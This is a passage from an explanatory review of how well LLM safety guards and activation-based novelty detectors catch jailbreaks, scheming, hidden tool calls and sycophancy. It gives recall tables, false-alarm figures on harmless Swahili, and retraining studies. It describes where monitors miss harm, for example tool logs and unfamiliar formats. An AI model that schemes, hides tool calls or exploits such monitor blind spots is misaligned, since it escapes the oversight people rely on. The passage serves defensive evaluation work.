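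However, the tie depends heavily on one test set. The 32-billion-parameter guard caught 24.8% of the scheming conversations, while the small guard caught 35.8% even without detectors. Without that test set, the large guard is slightly ahead. The result also did not hold for Gemma, where the 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors averaged 34.8% and the 27-billion-parameter guard alone averaged 40.4%. Adding both detectors to that larger guard raised its average by only 0.4 points.

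### False alarms on harmless Swahili

Guard and Mahalanobis distance together flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations but only 64.7% of the jailbreaks. The distance measures how unusual a conversation's activations are, and a new language can change them more than harmful content does. If a service had a million harmless conversations a day and 2% were in such a language, the system would raise about 19,700 false alarms on those and 9,800 on the rest.

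The guard alone flagged no harmless Swahili, but MOOD contains no harmful Swahili, so this result does not show whether the guard can judge the language. A guard that gives every Swahili text a low score would get the same result and miss all the harmful texts.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues test a guard that judges prompts only by how much they differ from its training text. They report an AUC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, after training only on safe English text. The safe test examples come from the same collection as the training text, so a detector that flagged everything not in English would do very well on the other 13 languages. The result therefore does not show how often the guard would flag harmless text in other languages. When the safe and harmful responses both came from hh-rlhf, no method they tested did much better than chance.

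Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that distance between a model's internal features is not the same as being outside the training distribution, and that larger models and combined scores do not remove the resulting errors. Training a guard can produce such errors by discarding distinctions that the training task does not require. If no training example required the guard to separate honest from dishonest reports about tools, the two kinds of report may have nearly identical activations.

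Feng and colleagues propose reducing false alarms by adding verified harmless examples to the detector's training data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the share flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no change in average recall on the test sets.

So few examples can have a large effect because the original data hardly varies in the direction of the new language. In a simplified case, $m$ new examples all lie at the same point, at distance $D$ from the mean of $N$ original ones. Ignoring the small shift in the mean, the new distance is

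$$D_{\text{new}} = \frac{D}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{m}{N}D^2}}$$

With 40,000 original examples, 20 new ones and a distance of 100, the new distance is about 41. But a harmful Swahili conversation with the same activations would get the same reduction. The fix therefore works only if harmful and harmless conversations in the new format have different activations, or if the guard can recognize the harm without the detector's help. The second condition would not hold for tool logs, since the guard missed nearly all the harmful ones.

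The fix also assumes that someone notices the new format, collects a representative sample and checks that the examples are harmless. Twenty examples may represent a single dataset of translations well, but they would not cover every tool and layout found in agents' tool logs.

A little labelled data from both classes is more informative. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on six language models. A detector fitted only to safe text flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless text from new domains. The researchers then labelled 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, and used these labels to adjust the scores separately for each cluster of similar texts, which reduced the false-positive rate to at most 4.1%. However, the labelled harmful examples came from the same sources as the harmful test data, so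 this no longer tests detection of harm the developers have never seen.

### Whether more varied training data is enough

Commercial guards train on many more kinds of failure than the MOOD guards, and that variety alone might help them handle new kinds. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some test sets to the training data. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because some test sets resemble each other. For instance, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

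They therefore made two comparisons for each test set. The "union" counts a conversation as caught if at least one of six guards flags it. Each of these guards was trained on the original data plus one of the other test sets. The "all-but-one" result uses one guard trained on all six other sets together. Both can benefit from training sets that resemble the test set, but only the second can benefit from training one model on different failures. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard.

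| Test set | Original guard | Union of six guards | One guard, six added sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Combining the data helped greatly with scheming and hidden tool calls, made little difference on four other sets, and did worse than the union on jailbreaks. The combined guard beat the union on scheming for all six models in the study. On hidden tool calls, it beat the union for all three Gemma models but not for the two larger Qwen models. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

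The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combined guard. Each of the six guards in the union is allowed to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the combined guard is limited to 1%. Small advantages for the union are therefore weak evidence against varied data, but the large gains on scheming are more convincing.

The gains on tool calls are harder to interpret. Each added test set contains only harmful conversations, so a guard could score better just by treating tool calls as harmful instead of safe. MOOD has no test set of harmless tool logs to measure the resulting false alarms.

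### Retraining after deployment

Developers can also use novelty detection to find out when a guard needs new training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar jailbreaks and then updates the guard on them. But all its examples in the new formats are harmful, so the guard could succeed by treating each format as a sign of harm.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors several kinds of change in a toxicity classifier's traffic. On later comments from Civil Comments, its measure of overall change in wording was 0.08, far below the 0.30 needed to trigger an update. But the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.3 points, enough to trigger one. A general novelty score can therefore miss a change in harm when the overall language stays similar.

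The evidence that the updates work is weaker. Xin and colleagues moved a classifier to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, and retrained it on 800 examples chosen mainly because the classifier was likely to get them wrong. Recall rose from 71% to 85%, but F1 averaged over the toxic and non-toxic classes stayed at about 0.53. The published figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 63% to 71%. The researchers also reset the threshold on DynaHate data to target 85% recall, so the classifier did not reach that figure through retraining alone.

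The monitor that tracks missed harm needs correct labels, which the researchers had because they ran the test on existing datasets. For live use, Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed human reviews or disagreement between models. Reviewers would have to check some of the conversations that the guard passed, because a sample of flagged conversations contains none of the harm the guard missed.
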